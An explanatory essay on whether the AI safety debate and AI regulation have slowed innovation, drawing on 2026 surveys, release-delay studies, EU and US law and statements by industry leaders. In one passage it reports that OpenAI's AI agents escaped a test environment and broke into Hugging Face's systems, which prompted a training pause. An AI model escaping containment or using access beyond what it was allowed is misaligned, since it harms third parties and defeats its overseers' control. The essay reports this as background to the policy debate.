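# Has the AI Safety Debate Slowed AI Innovation? Evidence from Industry Practitioners

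## The question and the kinds of evidence

The AI safety debate is the public and professional argument about the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause and what developers and governments should do to prevent them. It covers flawed products, criminal misuse and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Since 2023 it has led to open letters, company policies, a European Union law and several American state laws. Practitioners, meaning the people who build, fund, manage, sell or research AI systems, disagree about whether the debate has also slowed AI innovation.

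Industry practitioners gave seemingly conflicting accounts in 2026. Between February and June, DutchBasecamp, an organisation that helps start-ups expand abroad, surveyed 155 European founders and senior operators about the EU's digital rules. About 45% had paused or cancelled features, according to *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026), a release from CCIA, the trade association that helped to launch the study. By contrast, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan for a coordinated slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support for the idea, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry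 over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Altman wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

Both groups can be right. A founder who drops a feature to avoid a legal problem has slowed one product in one market. Amodei worries about how fast the best models improve, which European product rules may barely affect. Asking whether the debate slowed AI therefore requires specifying which part of the debate and which part of AI.

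### Three causes and four kinds of pace

People use "the safety debate" to mean three things: talk, voluntary safety practice and law. Talk is the argument itself, made through letters, essays, warnings and resignations. Voluntary safety practice is what a company does without being legally required to, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or holding back its release. Law is the set of rules a government can enforce.

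Talk, voluntary practice and law often arrive together, which is one reason people confuse them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That pause was voluntary practice, and the staff statement that followed a week later was talk. By early September the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety were calling agents that hack companies a "warning shot", in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the New York State Assembly. If an OpenAI product was delayed that autumn, an observer could blame the talk, the voluntary pause or the laws.

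Some laws have little to do with the AI safety debate. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and governs the personal data that companies use to train and run models. Any delay it causes is an effect of regulation, but weak evidence about the effect of the safety debate.

Pace, for its part, can mean the speed of change in at least four quantities:

- **Frontier capability:** how quickly the most capable general-purpose models improve. Only a few companies train such models.
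- **Releases:** how soon a finished model or product reaches users in a given market.
- **Adoption:** how quickly businesses put AI to use.
- **Start-ups:** how many people found AI companies, and how much money those companies raise.

Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, shows that public access can be delayed without setting back the frontier of AI capabilities at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* records that people in the EU waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app. During that time, the model ranked as the best in the world on one index of capabilities. European developers got the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, on the same day as American ones. The model therefore existed and was on sale, and a start-up in Berlin could build on it from the first day.

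### How an argument reaches the pace of work

Law in force is the most direct channel. Complying with it takes money and staff time and causes delay, and a law can also shut a market outright. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the directive as a sign that even a deregulating administration has limits.

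Firms also react to laws that they expect but that do not yet apply. Before the EU passed its AI Act, a survey summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon found that 16% of AI start-ups would consider giving up AI development or leaving the EU. Of the 15 venture investors surveyed, nine expected to concentrate on low-risk AI systems and two on high-risk start-ups. Postponing a law does not simply undo these reactions. Kid Parchariyanon, the founder of the investment firm SeaX Ventures, said in PYMNTS's *EU Slows AI Act Rollout While Industry Calls for Clarity Over Leniency* that shifting rules and timelines slow down hiring, partnerships and large-scale deployment. He is describing regulatory uncertainty, in which firms do not know what a rule will require, when it will apply or how officials will enforce it. This uncertainty can do harm even when the eventual rule is mild.

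Other channels don't require government action. Staff can press their employers, and Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the executives' calls of September 2026 came after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a dire warning. The order of events proves little, since the Hugging Face breach and the staff statement had come even earlier. Recruits can also influence companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell that to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward, and that he sometimes sees a similar dynamic with customers and the media. This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and nobody has measured the effect, but it describes a way for safety practices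 to spread through a competitive industry without a law.

Evidence from 2026 that warnings of disaster deter investors is mixed at best. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI postponed its own share offering until it could make confident decisions about safety, yet was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

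That suggests the debate may also speed up innovation. Warnings that a technology may be powerful enough to endanger humanity also imply that it is powerful, and the attention can attract money and talent. A company that takes safety seriously may attract researchers who help it build better models. In the same November essay, Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Because some effects of the debate slow the work and others speed it up, no one can determine the net effect by reasoning alone.

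### A short chronology

The AI safety debate was prominent in 2023, when OpenAI itself advocated licences for powerful models, but safety then faded from official language. Governments renamed their AI safety institutes and summits, and the second Trump administration set out to remove obstacles to AI. Concern returned in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes the agreement that postponed part of the EU's AI Act, and *EU could delay AI Act until 2027* (2025) covers the proposal that led to it. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei judges that the first call for a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of the day were too weak to teach safety researchers much.

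| Date | Event | Kind of cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models | Talk | Amodei |
| May 2024 | Leading AI companies sign the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary practice | CSIS |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act | Law | CSIS |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes S.B. 1047, a strict bill with a "kill switch" duty | Law that failed | CSIS |
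| September 2025 | California's governor signs the lighter S.B. 53 | Law | CSIS |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties | Expected law | *EU could delay AI Act until 2027* |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Law | CSIS |
| 7 May 2026 | EU negotiators move the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | Law postponed | Jordamøn |
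| 12 June 2026 | The US export control directive cuts off foreign access to Mythos and Fable | Law | CSIS |
| 28 July 2026 | AI company staff publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Talk | Nolan |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary practice | Basu |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which concern uses such as screening job applicants, had not begun to apply when founders complained in 2026. The EU had postponed them because the technical standards firms were to follow did not yet exist. Any costs from those duties by then came from preparing for them and guessing what they would require. In the United States, the strictest proposals failed, and those that became law require practices similar to what the large companies were already doing, such as publishing a safety framework (a policy on which tests and safeguards a company requires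 before it trains or releases a model). Such laws may change little, and any change will be hard to detect.

### The missing comparison

The effect of the safety debate, or of a rule, on the pace of AI innovation is the difference between the actual pace and the counterfactual, which is the pace there would have been without that debate or rule. We can observe only the actual pace, so every claim that the debate or a rule slowed or sped up innovation depends on a guess about the counterfactual, often an unstated one.

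Altman's remark that progress should be slower than it could be is a claim of this form, though he still expects progress to stay rapid. Rapid progress therefore does not show that safety work caused no delay. Similarly, a cancelled feature does not show that the rule caused the cancellation, since firms cancel features for many reasons.

A rough comparison can substantially change how we interpret a finding. ACT, a trade association for app developers, found that 58% of developers in the EU and UK reported launch delays because of regulation. So did 44% of American developers, although most of them called the delays moderate. If we treat the United States as a Europe with lighter rules, Europe's heavier rules account for the difference of 14 percentage points. This estimate is crude because American developers have rules of their own, the two groups differ in other ways, and a count of developers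 leaves out how long each delay lasted.

Timing is another difficulty, because leaps in capability cause alarm. The first of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The debate was therefore most intense while AI was advancing fastest. Someone who only plotted the two together might conclude that the debate speeds AI up, when rapid progress had caused the debate.

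### What each kind of evidence can show

Opinion is the weakest evidence of an effect, even when it comes from people who know the work well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is good evidence of what a senior insider believed should happen, but not of whether anything slowed. The article also reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, which is stronger evidence of a slowdown because it is an action.

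The next kind of evidence is self-reported delay. Founders know which launches they put off, while official statistics seldom record products that never appeared. But founders know less about what they would have done under different rules, and those with a grievance may be more likely to respond. DutchBasecamp recruited respondents partly through its own network and partner organisations, and CCIA says the results are not an estimate for all EU start-ups. The results also cover digital regulation as a whole, not just AI law.

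Release records do not rely on memory. GovAI, a research organisation, studied 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Measured against the American release, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. The reasons are less certain than the dates. GovAI's researchers worked from public sources and only "tentatively" attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its duties for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the period they studied.

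A comparison with a control group gets closest to the counterfactual. Researchers measure firms that a rule covers and similar firms that it does not, before and after the rule begins, and subtract one group's change from the other's. If investment fell by 10% among the covered firms and by 6% among the rest, the rule's estimated effect would be a fall of four percentage points, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. This method suits laws with a clear start date and a clear boundary, but it works badly for frontier AI because only a handful of companies train the leading models, they watch one another closely, and the safety debate reaches all of them at once.

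For frontier capability, the remaining kind of evidence is a model, meaning a calculation of how progress would go under different conditions. A forecaster assumes how much computing power, research labour and better methods each add to progress, then runs the calculation with and without, say, a six-week pause in training. This can address a question that surveys and release records cannot. The result is only as good as the assumptions, so a well-made control-group study is more trustworthy where one is possible.

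### Who gains from which answer

Nearly everyone who gives evidence on this question has a stake in it. CCIA, which represents large technology companies, published the founders' complaints while the EU was negotiating changes to its digital rules that CCIA wanted. Jensen Huang, who says the industry needs no new laws, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants each company to set its own pace, and a coordinated slowdown would bind Meta too.

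Advocates of slowing down also have interests at stake. A common limit could protect the companies already in front, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture (bending rules to its own benefit). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing but objected to leaving control with "a handful of entities". But a call to slow down also runs against part of Anthropic's interest, because a company preparing to sell shares has strong reasons to promise growth.

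Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, suggest being critical of arguments for deregulation that large incumbents make and smaller, younger firms oppose. Their own think tank discloses support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and several regulators. By that test, the European founders' complaints are hard to dismiss as lobbying by incumbents, even though an association of large companies publicised them. Many of the founders run small firms, and according to DutchBasecamp, they were asking for clear and workable rules rather than lower standards.

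## The view that safety talk and rules slow innovation

People who hold this view argue that safety rules take money, time and room to experiment away from the people who build AI, and that warnings of catastrophe do harm on their own by frightening investors, customers and lawmakers. European founders mostly make the argument about rules. Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes both arguments, and the Trump administration makes its own version of both.

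### Europe's request to stop the clock

In mid-2025, weeks before the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect, about 30 founders and investors asked EU governments to pause the Act. Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, published their letter. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted it within days of hearing Sweden's prime minister call for a freeze on enforcement. The signatories included Anton Osika of the software start-up Lovable and the venture investor Harry Stebbings. They wanted a workable plan for applying the law and "not a rushed ticking time bomb".

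The signatories asked for the AI Act to be delayed rather than repealed. According to FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause*, a central complaint was that the code of practice for general-purpose models was unfinished. Without it, founders expected each country to interpret the law differently, and some feared that only well-funded incumbents could afford to comply. Vestbee quotes their warning of "a fragmented, unpredictable regulatory environment" that would discourage investment.

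Larger companies made a similar request days later. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reports that executives of 46 firms, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Many of these firms use AI more than they develop it, and the executives argued that complex rules also threatened ordinary industries' ability to deploy it at scale. "Europe cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake," said Daniel Friedlaender of CCIA Europe in BetaNews' *EU urged to pause rollout of new AI rules*.

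Before the Act was final, more than 150 European executives had made the same forecast in an open letter. They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw their capital (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Critics of the pause disputed who was to blame for the late technical standards. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) holds industry participants mainly responsible. If so, some companies were citing a delay that industry had helped to cause. This criticism is probably weak when applied to small start-ups, which can seldom spare anyone for a standards committee.

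### How a rule slows a firm

Some compliance work takes about as long in a small firm as in a large one. Both have to read the law, decide which products it covers, write the required documents and keep them up to date. Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, estimated in testimony to a congressional committee that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take a company between 1,070 and 2,810 hours in the first year (*Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, 2025). The figures are rough, because he got them by prompting language models to act as a compliance officer, read the law and estimate the hours.

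The RAISE Act covers only large developers of frontier models, so a three-person start-up would never face this compliance burden. Still, the range can illustrate how the same fixed burden would affect firms of different sizes. The table assumes that each employee works 2,000 hours a year.

| | Three-person firm | 10,000-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in a year | 6,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Share taken by a bill of 1,070 hours | 18% | 0.005% |
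| Share taken by a bill of 2,810 hours | 47% | 0.014% |
| Compliance time per employee | 357 to 937 hours | 6 to 17 minutes |

The small firm loses the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.4 employees. If all three of its people build the product, they either build it much more slowly or the firm hires a lawyer with money it had raised for engineers. The large company can give the work to one or two people in its legal department. In practice, a large company has more to document because it sells more products, but its bill would have to be over 3,000 times as big to cost as much per employee. Lawmakers can remove the imbalance by exempting small firms, but a firm that outgrows the exemption then faces a sudden jump in costs.

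Requiring approval before launch delays a firm even when the paperwork is cheap. Software developers learn by releasing a version, watching what users do with it and changing it. If a firm could try a new version every week, but had to wait four weeks for a regulator to review each one before starting the next, it would get at most 13 attempts a year instead of 52. Rinehart sees a precedent in the electrification of factories. The switch from steam took decades, and according to the account he cites, it gathered momentum in the United States only after 1914–17, when regulatory changes let entrepreneurs experiment with new production methods.

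Few AI laws work this way, however. For uses such as screening job applicants, the EU AI Act has developers assess their own products. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 let companies decide whether the government reviews their new models, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). The argument about trial and error is therefore stronger against the licences that OpenAI advocated in 2023 than against most laws enacted since.

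Regulatory uncertainty slows a firm by making it worthwhile to wait. For example, a product might cost €1 million to build, none of which the firm can recover. In a year the firm will know whether the rule is mild, in which case the product earns €1.8 million, or strict, in which case it earns €0.4 million. Both are equally likely, so building now yields an average profit of €0.1 million. If the firm waits and builds only under the mild rule, it makes €0.8 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of €0.4 million. Waiting is better unless the lost year costs more than €0.3 million on average, so a sensible firm may postpone a product it expects to be profitable.

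This is the reasoning behind the lawyer Patrick Van Eecke's remark to SiliconANGLE (2025) that the AI Act neglected "the most important thing for industry, which is certainty". For the same reason, asking for a pause is risky, because it prolongs the wait unless officials use the time to settle what the law requires.

### Leaving, and who is left

Some firms may respond to rules by moving. In DW's *Europe's AI bosses sound warning on soaring compliance costs* (2024), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association DigitalEurope, blamed compliance costs for the departure of many of Europe's billion-dollar start-ups. She also claimed that a European company now spends more on compliance than on research and development, but DW reports no figures to support this.

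One founder's account in the same article gives reason to doubt that rules are the main cause. When Asparuh Koev co-founded the Bulgarian logistics firm Transmetrics in 2013, the advice he heard most often was to go to the United States. That was five years before the GDPR applied and eleven before the EU enacted the AI Act. Koev and Oleg Stavitsky, who runs the music app Endel, both point to Europe's shortage of funding. Stavitsky also blames regulation, which he says is "strangling innovation". The AI Act also binds foreign firms that sell in the EU, so a company that moves abroad can avoid it only by giving up European customers or serving them later.

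Heavy fixed costs could also protect incumbents by keeping out competitors that cannot afford to comply. Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia told DW that if Meta, Google and Microsoft could not make the rules work with their large legal teams, smaller companies had little hope. His point supports the claim that small firms suffer most, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that big firms benefit, since Meta had just withheld a model from Europe. CCIA also wanted the AI Act paused, which suggests that its large members did not expect to profit from it.

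### The patchwork of American state laws

Opponents of AI rules in the United States worry most about how many rules there are. Rinehart calls the proliferation of state laws the single biggest risk to AI innovation. A company that sells software online reaches customers in every state, and each state may define AI differently, require different reports and set different deadlines. Rinehart calls the resulting cost an invisible tax on research, hiring and product development.

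The size of that tax depends on how firms respond. If ten states each require 1,000 hours of work and none accepts work done for another, a firm faces 10,000 hours. If the firm can instead build one product that satisfies the strictest state, it faces little more than 1,000 hours, but that state's rules then in effect apply to the whole country. President Trump described this second outcome in July 2025 when he said that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules".

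Colorado is Rinehart's main example. Legislative staff first expected the state's 2024 AI Act to need no new money, then put its cost at nearly $650,000 a year. The state's budget director later estimated $2.5 million to $5 million, and Governor Jared Polis thought it might reach $6 million. Polis had criticised the Act when he signed it, and he later supported a federal moratorium on such state laws. These figures are forecasts of what the law would cost the state government. They are evidence that Colorado's legislators misjudged the law, but they don't show how much innovation companies gave up.

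Rinehart estimates that AB-1018, a failed California bill, would have cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. He also quotes Daniel O'Keefe, Connecticut's commissioner for economic development, who told state legislators that most businesses facing duties unique to one state "will default to shifting their operations elsewhere". O'Keefe was predicting the effect of a bill, and a firm that moves to another state is still part of the American AI industry.

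Rinehart proposes a narrow federal law that overrides state laws. He also wants Congress to rely on consumer protection, liability and other existing law before it writes anything new. The patchwork of state laws is a reason to have one rule instead of fifty, but that rule could be strict. Only his argument for relying on existing law first supports having fewer rules.

### The Trump administration's case against slowing down

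The Trump administration took this view more than a year before the executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. In January 2025 Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight. The next month Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive" European regulation, and in July the White House published a plan to speed up innovation with less federal scrutiny.

After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, this policy became an argument against named opponents. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters the next day, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Both men object that delay would lose the United States its lead. Their claim is about relative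 speed, so even a short delay could matter if the lead is small.

Trump also argued that the government needs no new powers. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) reproduces a 14 September post in which he wrote that the administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His claim about power had some basis, since he had used export controls in June to cut off two Anthropic models. But that episode also weakens the case that governing AI informally is better for innovation, because companies can prepare for a published rule but could hardly have planned for a sudden ban.

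David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, told the laboratories to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they had a selfish reason for caution, because a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack could face huge liability claims. This is a blunter version of Rinehart's argument that, under existing law, the threat of a lawsuit already makes companies careful. Amodei answers that one company cannot solve the problem by slowing down alone.

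Trump and Sacks contradict each other about the laboratories' motives. Garekar reports that Trump called the warnings a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. Sacks suspected them of "regulatory capture" at the expense of newer rivals. The same rules can't both ruin the leading companies and entrench them. Others around Trump criticized Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, personally. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo in which one of Trump's political advisers links Amodei to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement the adviser accuses of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". None of this shows whether a slowdown would harm the public.

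The administration did not change course. On 27 September Trump summed up his position as "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, 2026, *Let's go and let's win*), and he dined with Amodei hours later. Six companies signed the White House accord two days after that, and Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The one-page accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Basu notes that Trump described it to reporters as "morally binding". He evidently accepts some safety practice as long as the companies police themselves.

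### The claim that talk does harm by itself

Warnings about AI might slow innovation even without any law. A board that reads about rogue AI may postpone a purchase, an investor may choose another industry, and a legislator may block a data centre to please anxious voters. Huang has made this argument repeatedly. In January 2026 he said that when 90% of the messaging is about the end of the world, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful (quoted in TechSpot). In March he told an audience at Nvidia's conference, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026).

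By September Huang was harsher. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that doom predictions are "hurtful" and could scare young people away from college by convincing them that AI will take their jobs, according to Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*. When Klein asked about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied that the number had no basis in science. Hinton himself had called such estimates a "wild guess". But Huang also puts the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at exactly zero, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. He offers no data for his claims about frightened investors and students.

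The available figures give the claim little support. Basu notes that in the autumn of 2026, when alarm about AI safety was the loudest it had been, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a reported valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion.

Business customers do not seem especially frightened either. The share of American businesses that use AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.9% in September 2025, according to census figures in Rinehart's testimony. The share was 29.9% in the information sector and 3.0% in construction, a gap that is easier to explain by the kind of work people do than by what they have heard about catastrophe. A supporter of Huang's argument might blame fear for the small overall share, but Rinehart attributes slow adoption to the cost of reorganising work around a new technology, as happened with tractors and electricity.

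Safety talk would most likely slow innovation through lawmakers. Garekar describes growing pressure on Congress before the November 2026 elections as the public grew more negative about AI and data centres. But Congress had no firm plan to regulate, and voters have reasons to oppose a nearby data centre, such as its use of power and land, that are unrelated to rogue AI. The easiest harm to identify from safety talk fell on Anthropic, which was itself raising safety concerns. Curi and Caputo report that the attacks on Amodei worried investors as the company prepared to sell shares.

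### From a firm's cost to a loss of innovation

Economists who oppose early regulation base their case on opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose something else. They argue that the greatest harm from a rule is the loss of products that nobody develops, such as a drug or a tutoring program. These losses are real, but because nobody can see them, people can easily overlook or exaggerate them.

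Counting products that other laws held up exaggerates how much safety rules slow innovation. DW reported that Apple delayed three AI features in the EU in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld its model that summer, citing the unpredictability of European regulation in general.

When a firm drops or delays a product, the public can lose much less than the firm does. Suppose a start-up drops a product that would have been worth €1 million a year to its users, and a rival's product gives them €800,000 of that. The start-up may go bankrupt, but users lose only €200,000 a year. If the start-up instead launches six months late, they lose €100,000. The loss is much greater when the missing product was the only one of its kind, or when later inventors would have built on it. Even a large number of cancelled features therefore doesn't show how much the public lost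 unless we have some idea of what the features were.

Finally, a rule that slows innovation is a mistake only if the lost benefits exceed the harm the rule prevents. If a new hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants, delaying it until someone fixes it may leave everyone but the seller better off. Not everyone in the industry sees regulation as purely a disadvantage. Jarek Kutylowski, the founder of the German translation company DeepL, told DW that being more regulated than American rivals may bring some advantages, though he did not know whether they would be large enough to matter.

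## The view that safety work and clear rules help innovation

Many regulation scholars, responsible-AI managers and some developers are more confident than Kutylowski that regulation can help companies. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) call well-designed regulation the foundation of innovation. Eguiluz works for Adevinta, an online marketplace company that must comply with EU law.

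This view combines a claim about safety work with a claim about law. If safety work pays for itself, companies have a reason to do it voluntarily. An argument for a law on these grounds must also show that companies innovate more with the law than without it.

### How safety could save time

Tests can save time by finding faults before customers do. For example, a test might delay a launch by two weeks, while an undetected fault would force the company to withdraw its product for 26 weeks. If one product in five has such a fault and the test always catches it, testing delays each launch by two weeks but prevents an average of 5.2 weeks of withdrawal per product. Ignoring repair time, testing saves time overall if more than about 8% of products have the fault.

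A sensible company would run that test even if no law required it. Law matters more when a fault hurts someone other than the customer, such as a rejected job applicant, because the company may lose little by leaving the fault unfixed.

Trust could speed up adoption. Buyers often can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, so a careful company struggles to charge extra for safety, and nervous buyers avoid both. A credible certificate would help. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, says that the Act and related measures will strengthen the uptake of AI. There is some precedent in medicine. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah's *Regulation and Innovation*, a review commissioned by the British innovation agency, cites research in which drug regulation encouraged innovation by certifying quality.

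Eguiluz and colleagues prefer the example of aviation, where the risk of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million. They credit regulation, but aircraft technology also improved greatly over those decades. The evidence is weaker for digital products. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) report only small gains in consumer trust from some privacy rules.

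Common standards can replace checks that each company would otherwise design for itself. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites IBM's report that adopting shared standards for recording where data came from cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58%. IBM was reporting on its own programme, and it adopted the standards voluntarily.

Governments can also impose a standard. In the 1990s the EU required mobile networks to use GSM, which Nokia and Ericsson had helped develop, and both companies became world leaders. The United States let several standards compete. Meyers and de Streel use this case to show how a rule can help when no company wants to invest before it knows which technology will win. They also warn that a government that chooses too early may lock in a poor technology. The AI Act has not yet repeated GSM's success. Few other countries have adopted similar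 laws, so a European company that complies gains little advantage abroad.

Finally, settled law can end costly delays. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in 2012–22. Abiri credits fixed deadlines, clear expectations about evidence and better funding for reviewers. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator chooses whom to admit, so these were probably stronger firms from the start. Another study that Abiri cites estimated a more believable 15% increase in funding.

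The drug and sandbox figures compare good regulation with worse regulation, so they don't show that a firm moves faster with a good rule than with no rule. A ten-month review is much shorter than a 27-month one, but it still takes ten months. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah also cite research that found drug regulation raised the cost and risk of developing new medicines, and a study of 1960–80 that found small firms' research became less productive while large firms benefited from weaker competition.

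### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that tough environmental rules could make companies more innovative. Researchers have since split this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, into several versions. The weak version is that rules lead to innovation that would not otherwise have happened. The strong version is that the gain from this innovation exceeds the cost of complying, which leaves the company more productive than it would have been without the rule.

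If a rule costs a software company €200,000 a year, and its engineers comply by inventing an automatic testing tool they would not otherwise have built, the weak form holds. The strong form fails if the tool saves €80,000 a year in repairs, because the company is still €120,000 a year worse off. It holds if the tool saves €250,000, which leaves the company €50,000 a year better off.

Meyers and de Streel consider the evidence for the weak form reasonable and the strong form controversial, although some reviews of many studies support the strong form. A study of European countries from 1997 to 2009, summarised by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, found that environmental regulation increased patenting but had no effect on productivity, which supports the weak form but not the strong one. British research covering 2000–06 found that strict environmental rules reduced firms' optimal investment in other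 kinds of innovation. Some of the inventions that a rule prompts may therefore replace ones that firms would otherwise have made.

The strong form also needs an explanation for why the company in the example had not already built such a profitable tool. Porter's answer was that managers overlook opportunities until something forces them to look. Many economists doubt that this is generally true, since competition already rewards companies for cutting costs. A better answer is that markets sometimes fail. Companies may all be waiting for someone else to adopt a standard, or the harm may fall on people who are not their customers. Meyers and de Streel conclude from the wider literature that the hypothesis holds only where a rule corrects such a failure.

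The effect on innovation also depends on how strict the rule is. Studies often find that innovation rises with strictness up to a point and then falls. Very weak rules create paperwork without changing what companies build, while very strict ones drive companies out of the market. If this pattern applies to AI, American state laws that require large developers to do roughly what they already do should cost them little and lead to few inventions.

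It is unclear whether the Porter hypothesis applies to AI rules, because researchers have hardly tested it on digital regulation. Officials can measure carbon emissions, put a price on them and let companies find the cheapest way to cut them. They have no comparable measure of unfairness, or of the risk that people lose control of an AI system, so they can't easily tell when a rule is too strict.

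The closest available evidence comes from other kinds of regulation, and it is mixed. In the studies that Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah review, strict regulation of telecoms prices and market access generally reduced innovation, whereas American information security rules stimulated it. The security rules are more like AI safety rules, but they are a single case. Evidence from the GDPR is less encouraging. European lawmakers hoped it would create a thriving privacy technology industry in Europe, but the United States now leads that field. Some firms also responded by switching from radically new products to small improvements.

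### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, applies these arguments to the race between the United States and China. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He says this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead in AI lasts, that oversight slows development substantially, and that getting ahead makes a country safer. He argues that if each government deregulates because it fears the other, both end up exposed to more dangerous AI and neither gains a lasting advantage, an outcome he calls "mutually assured deregulation."

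On the first assumption, Abiri notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025 on a public ranking based on users' preferences. This weakens Donald Trump and Mike Johnson's case for protecting the American lead, although a narrow lead is also easier to lose. Abiri would reply that a lead of a few months is hardly worth having. He accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if being ahead for a year brought decisive strategic benefits, so the disagreement is largely about what a country could do with that year.

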